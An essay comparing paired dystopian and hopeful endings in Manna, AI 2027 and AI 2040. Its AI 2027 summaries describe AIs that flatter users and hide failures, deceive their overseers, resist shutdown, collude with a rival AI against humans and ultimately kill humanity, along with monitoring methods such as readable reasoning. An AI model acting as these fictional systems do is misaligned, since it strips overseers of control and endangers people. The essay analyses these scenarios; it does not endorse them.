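# Paired Dystopian and Hopeful Endings in Stories of the AI Transition: Manna, AI 2027 and AI 2040

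## What paired endings are

Paired endings present one bad future and one good one, in a single work or in companion works, so that the reader compares them. Novelists and climate negotiators have used them, and since the early 2000s several writers have applied them to the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence. In *Manna* (2003), Marshall Brain, the science writer who founded HowStuffWorks, contrasts an America run by management software with a prosperous Australia. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025, splits partway through into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long account of how things could go well.

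### Scenario, forecast and recommendation

A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of one possible future. A forecast is what the author thinks is likely to happen. A recommendation is what the author thinks should be done, whether or not it is likely.

The easiest way to tell forecasts, recommendations and scenarios apart is to ask what would show the author wrong. Events can refute a forecast. A recommendation is wrong if following it would turn out badly or if somebody has a better plan, but it can be right even if nobody follows it. A scenario on its own commits the author to little more than the claim that its steps are consistent with each other. It is a format that people use to present forecasts, recommendations and thought experiments.

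The AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, presents the first as a prediction and the second as a recommendation. *AI 2027* states at the start, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and says twice more, where the endings split and after the hopeful one, that it is not a recommendation. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that it is worth recommending what would actually be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

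The labels overlap a little, though. *AI 2027* does not endorse many of the decisions in its slowdown ending but still says that choosing to slow down was better than choosing to race. The AI Futures Project calls its recommended path "plausible enough to aim for", which makes the recommendation partly a forecast.

The steps within a scenario also differ in how much the author is asserting. A conditional claim has the form "if this happens, that follows" and leaves open how likely the "if" is. "If the company keeps relying on a deceptive AI, that AI will shape its own successor" can be true even if no company ever does so. A stipulated assumption is something the author makes true in the story without arguing that it would happen. *AI 2040* rests on a very large one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government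 does what we recommend". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when it has reason to.

A stipulation that large would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it is nearly unavoidable in a recommendation, because a plan describes what happens when people carry it out. The reader only needs to know whether the text is a forecast or a recommendation.

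### Three ways to pair two futures

*Manna* sets both futures in the same world at the same time, rather than branching into alternative endings, and its narrator lives in the bad one before flying to the good one. The American half begins with algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times and judges people's work. A program called Manna manages the staff of a fast-food chain this way, talking to them through headsets. Automation then advances until robots house the unemployed in welfare dormitories made of a cheap fired foam. One Goodreads reviewer remarked that the fast-food chain already exists as Uber and Lyft.

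The story turns in chapter 5, when two visitors from Australia tell the narrator that he is living with "the worst that the robots have to offer" and that their own country has the best. Brain gives the two countries much the same technology but different rules of ownership, so the contrast is mostly an argument about who owns the machines.

The story is short, at eight chapters, and Brain put it online for free alongside a Kindle edition. On the contents page, he says he is offering "two contrasting outcomes" and asks which of them society will choose. He is inviting readers to choose more than he is forecasting, and he implies a recommendation. Karl Widerquist, a political philosopher who reviewed the book for Basic Income News (2014), read it as a thought experiment that also makes a case for basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, which Brain had long advocated.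 It is hard to say how many people have read it. Users of Hacker News, a programmers' forum, submitted *Manna* at least seven times between July 2011 and May 2024, and nearly all of those threads drew a single comment, so people evidently keep finding the story but don't discuss it much.

**Two branches from one story.** Here both endings follow from the same events, called the shared story, and part at an event or decision called the branch point. The path from there to the worse outcome is the dark branch, and the path to the better one is the hopeful branch. In *AI 2027* the shared story runs from mid-2025 to October 2027, by which time researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, have troubling but inconclusive evidence that their most capable AI is working against them. At the branch point, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The dark branch,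 called the race ending, finishes with human extinction, while the hopeful branch, called the slowdown ending, finishes with people alive, rich, and beginning to settle the solar system.

The plot of AI 2027 depends on two ideas, superintelligence and alignment. Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI 2027 describes the first such system in its slowdown ending as better than Einstein at physics and better than Bismarck at politics. Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. This is difficult in the story for a reason that also applies today. A company can write down principles and train a model on them, but it can't reliably check whether the model adopted them or only learned to look as if it had. An AI that faithfully serves its makers is also only as good as they are, so the slowdown ending solves the technical problem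 but leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful technology on Earth.

Each ending has an end state, which is the lasting condition in which the story leaves the world, and a path, which is how the world gets there. One can be much better than the other. In *AI 2027*, the slowdown path takes about three years of story time, and its end state is a federal world government with United Nations branding and American control. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever gives its power back.

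Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it readable. They released it on 3 April 2025. The shared story and the slowdown ending, including their explanatory boxes, run to roughly 24,000 words, not counting the race ending. They drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the other because they "wanted to also depict a more hopeful way things could end". Besides being accurate, they hoped to start a public debate about where AI is heading, and they planned prizes for the best rival scenarios.

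AI 2027 started the debate it was meant to start. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and the audience later grew into the millions. Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027.

**A hopeful companion, published later.** An author can also leave the first work unchanged and write the good outcome as a separate text. *AI 2027* said in 2025 that later work would set out actual policy recommendations, and that these would look quite different from its slowdown ending. *AI 2040* is that later work. Alexander says that it begins in a similar timeline, heading toward either the end of the world or permanent rule by a technological oligarchy, until America starts making good decisions. The US and China then strike a deal to slow down and hold AI for years at about the level of the best human minds, short of superintelligence.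 The title gives the year in which superintelligence arrives. Without the deal, the scenario has it arriving in 2030.

The slowdown ending is the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, but compared with *AI 2040* it looks more like one of two ways to fail, because a handful of people end up with power and the public depends on their good behavior. Someone who reads both scenarios will have a different idea of what the good outcome is supposed to be than someone who reads only *AI 2027*.

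AI 2040, the hopeful companion to AI 2027, was released on 9 July 2026, and Axios had the first look. Four of its six authors (Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean) also worked on AI 2027, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them. Alexander contributed less this time, and he and the group decided not to list him as an author, partly so he could discuss it more freely. The PDF is 90 pages long, according to an explainer by the Japanese company Timewell, and has more than a dozen supplements. AI 2040 also briefly sketches other plans, including racing at full speed and halting indefinitely.

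Reader numbers for *AI 2040* are harder to find than for its predecessor, though the podcast 80,000 Hours recorded a long interview with Kokotajlo within three weeks of publication. The justification Alexander remembers best for the work is that it should serve as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes something about AI, a voter can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

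### Older pairs

Paired dystopian and hopeful stories did not begin with AI. Aldous Huxley published *Brave New World* in 1932 and *Island* in 1962. *Brave New World* describes a stable, contented world state that breeds its citizens in hatcheries and keeps them docile with a drug called soma. *Island* describes Pala, a small, humane society that also has a drug and raises children partly outside the family, but uses both to make people more aware. In a 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that he regretted giving its hero only two options, an insane civilization or a primitive village, and that he would now add a saner third one. *Island* is therefore a companion text in the same sense as *AI 2040*, because Huxley went back and supplied what he thought was missing. However, a neighboring dictator's troops take over Pala on the final pages.

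Christiana Figueres and Tom Rivett-Carnac came closer to the branching form in *The Future We Choose* (2020), a nonfiction book about climate change. Figueres had led the United Nations climate secretariat through the negotiation of the 2015 Paris Agreement, and Rivett-Carnac was her political strategist. Two early chapters describe daily life in 2050. In "The World We Are Creating", governments made no cuts to emissions beyond those they had pledged in 2015, and the planet is on course for more than 3°C of warming by 2100. In "The World We Must Create", the world has halved its emissions every decade since 2020 and is holding warming to 1.5°C. The comparison is clean because both chapters are set in the same year and differ mainly in how much emissions were cut. The "must" in the second title also makes the recommendation explicit, whereas Huxley left readers to infer his.

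### Two questions about the device

Paired endings are appealing because they seem to show something a single story can't, that the future is open and people's decisions will settle it. It is less clear that they show this honestly. Two endings of similar weight can look equally likely, even if the author doesn't think they are. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the race ending was the only realistic path in AI 2027 and that the other ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles". If he is right, a reader who takes the split as a choice between two available futures has learned something false.

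The other question is whether the hopeful branch gets less detail than the dark one, and if so, why. People often suspect that writers can describe disaster step by step but success only vaguely. Alexander thinks the problem goes well beyond writers, and says that "people can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". But the longest good outcome among these works fills 90 pages before the supplements.

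## Two societies in one timeline: America and Australia in Manna

Jacob Lewis narrates all of *Manna*. He is 15 and working at a burger restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, when a computer program takes over from the manager, and he leaves America roughly fifty years later. The first four chapters are set in America. In the fifth, two visitors describe Australia to him, and in the last three he lives there.

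### How America gets there

Some restaurants in the Burger-G chain run well and others are chaotic, and one bad visit can put a customer off the whole chain. The company hires a consultant to write software that will replace the managers. The program, Manna, runs on a PC in the back corner. It uses data from the cash registers and time clock to track how busy the restaurant is and who is on shift, and customers can press help buttons to report a dirty restroom or a full trash can. Manna keeps a list of jobs and assigns them one at a time, by voice, through a headset. An employee cleaning the restroom is told to put the warning cone outside the door, says "OK", and hears the next instruction. Afterwards Manna may send a colleague to check the work.

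Jacob finds this creepy for about a day and then rather likes it. Manna never yells, the steps are easy, and the shift goes by quickly if he stops thinking. His father, an airline pilot, comes in for lunch, asks how the headset works and tells him he is "nothing but a piece of a robot". He asks whether Jacob knows what will happen if the system spreads. Jacob has two minutes left on his break, so he goes back to work.

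After three months of debugging, worker performance has nearly doubled. The chain, which has about 1,000 restaurants, cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers and saves nearly $100 million a year, plus another $150 million from better staffing and higher productivity. Everyone had expected robots to replace the burger flippers, but a program on a PC has replaced middle management instead. The chain's rivals then have to install similar software to compete. I think this is the most convincing step in the book, because it doesn't require anyone to be malicious or stupid.

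In an earlier version of the text, Brain dated the first installation to May 17, 2010. A passage in the 2006 Robotic Nation blog post *straight out of manna* has Burger-G taking the software nationwide in 2011 and finishing the management cuts by 2012. The text now on his website keeps May 17 but has no year. Removing the years turned the opening from something close to a forecast, with the wrong timing, into a scenario.

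Chapter 2 describes successive versions of Manna. The first can schedule people's hours. Version 2 can phone and email them and call in a replacement when somebody doesn't turn up. Version 3 can fire them. When a friend of Jacob's arrives late for the third time, he works normally for half an hour before Manna sends him to the back of the store. A security guard is waiting there with three sheets of paper, which the software reads aloud to him. Version 4 times each task, so a cleaner who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a job hears that the industry average is 3 minutes 30 seconds. Another friend, Brian, works at a supercenter where Manna plans everyone's route and breaks so that he never meets a colleague. He guesses that the software is programmed to treat conversation as waste.

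Workers have little chance of escaping this by changing employers, because nearly every company with minimum-wage staff uses Manna or something like it. The companies share performance records, so a worker fired for lateness by one won't be hired by the others. Manna comes to manage about half of all American workers, who earn the minimum wage because their only alternative is to earn nothing. It also fires people who turn down too many last-minute calls, so workers can't rely much on the printed schedule.

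An economist might object that shared records should help good workers too, since a rival could see who is fast and offer them more. Brain doesn't address this directly, but the story suggests an answer. Manna supplies the judgment, so a fast cleaner is worth little more than an average one, and plenty of unemployed people want the job. Brain extends the idea to surgery, which hospitals split into steps that lower-paid technicians can learn, with one surgeon overseeing them. It is less clear whether wages would fall this far without mass unemployment, because by this point the story has both the software and the unemployment, and Brain doesn't separate their effects.

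Employers have now built a fair amount of what Manna's early versions do. In February 2026 Burger King was testing a voice assistant called Patty in the headsets of staff at 500 American restaurants, according to Durbin's *Burger King tests AI headsets that will know if employees say 'welcome'* (2026). Patty explains recipes, warns managers about low stock and can track when workers say "please" and "thank you". It also connects to the cash registers and suggests who could cover a shift, according to Inc.'s *Burger King's new AI assistant is designed to be helpful*. Burger King calls it a coaching tool and says it isn't for scoring individuals. Some other fast-food systems do score and rank each worker, and the results can affect schedules, discipline and job security, according to QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026). IELCC, a labor research center at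 the University of California, Riverside, found that Californians working under AI surveillance report more stress, more pressure to meet quotas and more fear of discipline. Abroad, Coworker.org's *What we're seeing impact workers from the government shutdown to union-busting* (2025) describes sanitation workers who were fined for resting while they wore "wellness" devices. The resemblance to Manna is weakest on productivity. A researcher named König, who reviewed the studies of employee monitoring in 2025, found little to suggest that it improves performance and told Scientific American that it matters less than employers assume. His review doesn't quite test Brain's claim, because Manna also gives step-by-step instructions. Patty also reports to human managers, whereas Manna replaces them, and neither Durbin nor QSR Web mentions rival chains trading workers' records, as they do in the story.

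In chapter 3, robots gain vision after years of having working legs and hands. A university team solves the problem by linking 1,000 video game consoles into a $500,000 machine with nearly the processing power of a human brain. A few years later, a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000. Hundreds of manufacturers have prototypes within a year. Within two years, Burger-G is testing a restaurant without staff on the site where it first installed Manna, using the same program to instruct robots. Jacob's father was a pilot, but airlines have already stopped using human pilots after two who were secretly terrorists killed nearly 50,000 people. Roughly half of American workers are in low-paid service jobs, and Jacob remarks that nobody seems to have thought about how these workers will support themselves.

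He keeps a job longer than most because he has become a teacher and then an administrator. When the education department automates his job too, Manna fires him on a Friday afternoon. Its data already show that he can't pay the next month's rent, that all his relatives are on welfare and that nobody has offered to take him in. Two robots walk him out, ask him whether he has another job, someone to stay with or any hidden means of support, and put him on a bus.

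The bus takes Jacob to a dormitory built of terrafoam, a cheap fired foam. The government used to send welfare recipients a check, but it decided that giving them choices was expensive and now houses and feeds them directly. Jacob's building is a windowless brown cube, 417 feet along each edge, designed for 76,800 people. Each room measures 5 feet by 10 and holds a bed and a television, and the government is adding bunk beds to double the number of residents. Robots serve acceptable food in 15-minute shifts and keep everything spotless. Residents can walk outside, but if they go too far, robots politely turn them back with an excuse such as a flash flood or a rabid dog. Jacob has ignored the robots twice, and each time they injected him and he woke up in his room.

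People cannot change this by voting or rioting. Only candidates backed by the rich get on the ballot, cameras and microphones cover almost all public space, and the authorities jail people for merely discussing a protest. Jacob's roommate Burt also doesn't expect the rich to help. He points out that Jacob's family had a swimming pool while billions of people lived on a dollar or two a day, and that Jacob did nothing about it, so he sees no reason for today's rich to behave differently. Burt laughs when Jacob answers that one swimming pool would have made no difference and that somebody has to redesign society.

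### The Australia Project

The visitors, Linda and Cynthia, tell Jacob about someone who did redesign one. Eric Renson was an American active in open source software, which anyone can use for free because nobody owns the code. He saw Manna in its earliest phases, tried to fight it and gave up. He then asked whether the open source idea could apply to physical things.

Renson imagines a group that owns a large piece of land, with its ores, soil and sunlight, and robots that can mine, farm, build and make more robots. The group has no one to pay for materials, energy or labor, so its goods cost it nothing. He concludes that in a robotic world everything can be free, and that everyone should get an equal share. Jacob immediately sees a difficulty, since rich people already own the land and won't give it up.

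Renson formed a corporation, 4GC, Inc., and raised a trillion dollars by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each. He paid $250 billion for 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback, about $260 an acre, and also bought mines, factories and companies around the world. Making a billion people self-sufficient cost about $600 billion in all. Once the work was under way, Australia's citizens voted to merge with the project, so it now covers the whole continent, about two acres for each shareholder.

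The shareholders own the robots jointly, and nobody may have more than one share's worth of the benefits. Each person receives 1,000 credits a week without having to do anything. An outfit costs 6 credits, and most housing costs 100 to 500 a week. Prices cover only the resources an item uses, because the robots don't have to make a profit. People who want something big can pool their credits, which is how the project got its space elevators. A successful clothes designer becomes famous but doesn't earn money for the work.

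The comparison with software is weaker than Linda makes it sound. Open source code can be free because copying it costs almost nothing, but nobody can copy an acre of beachfront. Brain accounts for this with credits, which ration whatever stays scarce, such as energy, in equal shares. So "everything is free" means that nobody has to work for an equal share, which is a more modest and believable claim. Brain doesn't explain who sets the prices, or how the project decides who gets the beachfront.

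Before leaving the dormitory, Jacob has to sign a sheet of nine principles, each three words long. Some are moral, such as telling the truth and doing no harm, and others describe institutions. Nobody owns anything, although people keep what they have until they die or send it back for recycling. Nothing is anonymous, so the system logs everyone's movements, and it also logs when somebody looks up someone's path. After he arrives, he has six weeks of orientation, along with about 400,000 other newcomers a day, and anyone who settles in badly repeats it.

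On the third day Linda tells him about Vertebrane, in private because the news "freaks some people out". Robotic surgeons replace three vertebrae at the top of the spine with a computer, sever the spinal cord and reroute it through the machine, and tap the nerves for sight, hearing, taste and smell. The user can then make calls by thinking, see arrows on the walls that nobody else sees, or enter a virtual world with all five senses. Vertebrane can also exercise the body while the mind watches a film. It records everything its user senses and does, and robot referees, or "refs", monitor the feed. If someone seems about to hit another person with a bat, a ref disconnects the brain from the muscles and takes over the body. Offenders then go for retraining. The refs also step in when someone screams obscenities in public.

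### Why there is no branch point

In *Manna*, the dormitories and the Australia Project exist side by side, so the story has no branch point. Jacob can move from one to the other because his father, who disliked the headset from the day he first saw it, bought two shares in Jacob's name years earlier. Jacob had never heard of the project, and he decides only whether to accept. Each person can use just one share, so he gives the spare to Burt.

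America and Australia have the same basic technology at the same date, so a reader can blame America's dormitories only on the machines being owned by a small class. Linda also attributes Australia's lead in technology to ownership. She says the American economy shrank because so many people lost their incomes, and that rich Americans would rather sue each other than cooperate on large projects.

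The two societies differ in more than ownership, though. The Australian one started with half a continent and a trillion dollars, its members asked to come and signed the rules in advance, and the refs can stop most crimes before they happen. A society with all that might be pleasant under several systems of ownership, and one with common ownership but no refs might turn out quite different from Linda's.

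In the plot, American society never makes the choice that Brain offers on his contents page. Companies adopt Manna one by one to keep up with each other, and by the time people like Jacob want something else, they have no way to get it. The Australian society comes from one man's plan and a billion separate purchases. When Brain discussed the book on the podcast The Future And You in 2012, the episode notes described the world as on track toward the bad future, which fits the plot better than an open choice does.

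Brain leaves out much of how the better society came to exist and survive. He accounts for the land and the money, at least on paper, but not for how Renson persuaded a billion people to pay $1,000 each for a country that didn't exist yet. The price also matters more than Brain acknowledges. The people in Burt's speech live on a dollar or two a day, so a share would cost them between 500 and 1,000 days' income. Burt gets out only because Jacob's father bought one share more than Jacob could use.

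He also leaves out defense. The project owns a continent full of automated factories, and America's rich control a military, intelligence agencies and robotic security forces. Cynthia says the American robots let shareholders leave because each departure means one less person to feed. That doesn't explain why the American elite would leave such a rich project alone, or why other governments would let a private corporation buy up mines and factories around the world.

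Burt says America can't change, Jacob has no plan to change it, and the Australians don't offer one. They collect their shareholders and leave everyone else in the dormitories. At 400,000 arrivals a day, moving a billion people would take just under seven years, and Brain doesn't say whether anyone can buy a share after that. In the last chapter, Jacob compares his new life with his old one but never mentions the people left behind.

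### Whether Australia is a utopia

Jacob remarks that Vertebrane, which puts a voice in people's heads, sounds familiar. Linda replies that it is nothing like Manna. She says Manna gives orders, times people and shocks them through a collar, while with Vertebrane "you are always in control". But a few minutes later she explains that the refs can take control of Jacob's muscles.

The two systems are more alike than she admits. Both watch people constantly and can act before anyone has done anything wrong. Jacob also gets used to them similarly. The headset felt strange for a day or so, and by the end of orientation he no longer notices the implant. He agrees to the surgery in the conversation where he first hears about it. Nobody tells him whether he could refuse. Refusing would at least be awkward, since residents order goods through Vertebrane and the rest of the orientation takes place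 in virtual space. He later leaves it in pass-through mode for days at a time, where it adds nothing to what he sees and hears. Brain doesn't say whether the refs are still watching then.

The two societies also differ. Manna serves the owners of the companies that use it, while nobody in Australia profits from the refs, and Australians fill their days as they like. Linda says everyone helps make the rules, and the log of who has looked up whose movements makes the watching at least partly mutual. But these safeguards depend on how the rules get made, which is one of the things Brain describes least. Jacob says that orientation covered voting and government, but not what he was taught about them.

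In chapter 8, Jacob asks what would stop someone from taking over the system and turning everyone into zombies. Linda, who admits she is no engineer, answers that nobody can upload a program into a human brain, because a mind examines what it learns before acting on it. She says Vertebrane works the same way and has a stricter moral code than most people. She simply asserts that somebody solved the alignment problem. Her analogy also proves less than she thinks, since people do get talked into terrible things. She adds that the project's machines used to run human-written code blindly, so the takeover Jacob worries about was apparently possible for some period.

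Burt's fate is odd. He becomes a "Vite", one of roughly half the population who live almost entirely in virtual space. Vites need a small room, plain food and somewhere to exercise, and researchers are working on racks that would keep their brains alive without their bodies, at 2.5 liters each. Burt spent more than ten years in a tiny room with a television before moving to Australia, where he asks for another small room, this time with virtual reality. He chose this one and can leave it, which matters a great deal, and Brain would probably say it is the whole difference. Jacob settles in a village modeled on colonial Williamsburg, where he grows food and makes clay pots, and he is happier than he has ever been. Neither man has much need for large projects such as a space elevator, but the two characters we know best use their freedom in opposite ways.

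In his Basic Income News review, Widerquist expected that some readers wouldn't find Australia utopian. He pointed out that the characters willingly give a centralized computer system a great deal of power over their bodies in exchange for security, and he thought readers would fear misuse of that power even though the book ignores the danger. That is slightly unfair, since Jacob does raise the concern, but one paragraph of reassurance is not much better than ignoring it. I agree with Widerquist's main point. Australia is far better than the dormitories but has serious risks of its own, and Brain treats them as Jacob's nervousness about a new device.

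A reader can reject the implant and still accept the economics, because people can own robots jointly without having their spinal cords severed. This supports Widerquist's reading of the book as a case for basic income. The weekly credits resemble a basic income, since everyone gets the same amount without having to work for it. He noted that the story quickly moves past basic income to a society with no need for paid labor, and he thought the warning about America was the most important part for supporters of the policy.

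The American half partly supports Brain. The dormitories begin when the government replaces welfare checks with rooms and meals, so losing cash support is part of the dystopia. But the plot suggests that a basic income might not last. The Australians' income is a return on machines they own. Americans would have to tax a small class of owners who, as Linda puts it, want nothing to do with taxes. By chapter 4, those owners also decide which candidates can run. A reader who accepts this should want people to own a share of the robots, or at least to win a basic income before the owners control elections. Brain presumably thought a basic income could work if it came early enough, but *Manna* doesn't show America trying one.

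## One story with two endings: race and slowdown in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, ten people make the decisive choice by vote in October 2027, whereas nobody in *Manna*'s America ever decides to build the dormitories.

### The shared story

The story follows OpenBrain, an American company that the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is also fictional.

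OpenBrain bets on using AI to speed up AI research, and AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 with a model called Agent-1, 3 in January 2027 with Agent-2, 4 in March with Agent-3, and 10 by June. In September, Agent-4 raises the multiplier to about 50, or roughly a year of progress every week. Each model helps build the next, and by the summer most of the company's human researchers have little left to contribute.

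Competition with China increases the pace further. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. From then on, anyone who wants OpenBrain to slow down has to explain why China wouldn't overtake it.

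Most people see little of this until July 2027, when OpenBrain announces that it has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do) and releases a cheap version of Agent-3. Companies nearly stop hiring programmers. One in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is minus 35%.

The alignment problems start when OpenBrain changes how its models think. Earlier models write out their reasoning in English, so people can read it. In March 2027 OpenBrain lets Agent-3 pass its internal numbers straight back to itself, because they carry far more information than written words. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese", and no human can read it. Training makes the problems worse because it mostly rewards success at hard tasks. OpenBrain can check honesty only where there is a clear right answer, so elsewhere the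 models learn to look honest.

Agent-3 flatters people and covers up its failures, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 plots against its overseers and deceives them. It wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it intends to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain.

OpenBrain's safety researchers notice several warning signs, each of which could have an innocent explanation. They ask the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until they know more. Management hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House also worries that OpenBrain itself is becoming too powerful,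 so it puts several officials on a new Oversight Committee with the company's leaders.

The authors are less confident in their forecast the further ahead it goes. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends. The events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development, and they think that part could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. By October, they are guessing at the strategy of AI smarter than they are, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

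### Six to four

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that if it is misaligned they risk an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests that OpenBrain compromise by keeping Agent-4, giving it more safety training and monitoring, and carrying on at nearly full speed. According to the summary on the *AI 2027* website, the people deciding also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

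Readers then click on one of two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two of the ten members vote differently, the smallest change that can reverse the result. The slowdown ending explains the vote by public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but both are already present in the shared story, so the endings first differ at the vote.

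### The race ending

After the vote, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

In November 2027 OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company. It is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it keeps giving the committee reasons to trust it. The members are easy to persuade because they have already decided that things are probably fine. In the same month China's leader offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears losing the race, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that the AIs may be misaligned. Most Americans favor talks, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

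This refusal is easy to overlook because the website has the reader choose an ending at the vote. But AI 2027 describes the end of 2027 as probably the last time when people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The committee and the President therefore have about two more months to change their minds, and a treaty is on offer for part of that time.

By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are using Agent-5 as an adviser, many of them for hours every day. AI 2027 deliberately doesn't give Agent-5 the power to talk anybody into anything. Agent-5 lobbies much as corporate lobbyists do, but with better advice and faster answers, and AI 2027 argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary lobbyist.

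OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Many people lose their jobs, but the government, on Agent-5's advice, handles the change so well that they are happy about it. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. The two AIs have privately agreed to support each other against the humans. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the usual regulations don't apply and AIs direct the building of factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

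In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms buildup and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. It actually has the goals of the two AIs that designed it. Meanwhile, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and everyone can collect a luxurious basic income, so most people think somebody has solved alignment.

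By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it starts expanding into places where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors. By 2035 robots have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun, and laboratories and datacenters cover the Earth.

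### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first leaves Agent-4 running but locks the memory that its half a million copies share, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them giving contradictory answers. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and it restarts older models to carry on the work.

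The researchers then build Safer-1, which reasons in English. They don't train it to make its reasoning look nice, because that would only teach it to hide things. Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, since its training is largely the same, but it can't plot much without someone seeing it in its reasoning.

In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rival companies' leaders accept this in return for a place in the project, and the committee grows to between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the President. Its members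 have begun to realize that someone will have to give an obedient superintelligence its orders. A few fantasize about taking over the world, but nobody tries, some because they have scruples and others because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The committee agrees that all members must approve any change to the AI's principles, and that every member can read everyone else's conversations with it.

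OpenBrain has lost its lead by December because of the slowdown. China wants both countries to slow down because it fears that America's five-to-one advantage in computing power will soon be decisive, and it is considering war if it can't get an agreement. Diplomats discuss a pause, a shared research project and an international inspection agency, but take no action.

In January 2028 the researchers produce Safer-2, using a method they found by training copies of Safer-1 in different ways and reading their reasoning to see which principles they really adopted. Safer-2 is aligned, and people can still read its thoughts. They can't read those of its successor, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can, and OpenBrain plans to continue like this, with each AI checking a smarter one. China is afraid of falling further behind and settles for a quick alignment method that fails.

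In the hopeful branch of AI 2027, the slowdown lasts about four months, after which America competes as hard as before. In February, Safer-3, an AI that is better than the top human experts at nearly everything, gives the President three options: hold back and let China win, race, or make a deal. He decides to race.

Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April 2028. The human researchers can't keep up with its work, and AIs wrote most of the tests that show it is safe. Some of the team beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

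The hopeful ending also has a deal, but the AIs reach it first. In June, American diplomats tell the Chinese that their AI, DeepCent-2, is probably deceiving them, and the Chinese suspect a trick. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits it doesn't care about China, and offers to sell the country out. Safer-4 gives it a minority of the resources in space in return for its cooperation, and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The Chinese government hears only about a peace treaty. Both countries start replacing their chips with new ones that run only an AI called Consensus-1, which enforces both the public treaty and the secret deal.

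The Vice President, who was trailing badly in the polls in March, benefits from the peace. The committee has let both parties use AI advice on roughly equal terms, and he wins the November election easily.

In 2029 robots and fusion power become common, many diseases become curable, and foreign aid and basic income end poverty even in developing countries. Inequality soars, though everyone has enough. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime. Around 2030 protests break out in China, and a bloodless coup, which the AIs on both sides have planned for years, brings down the Communist Party. Elections follow, and countries join an American-led world government and start settling the solar system.

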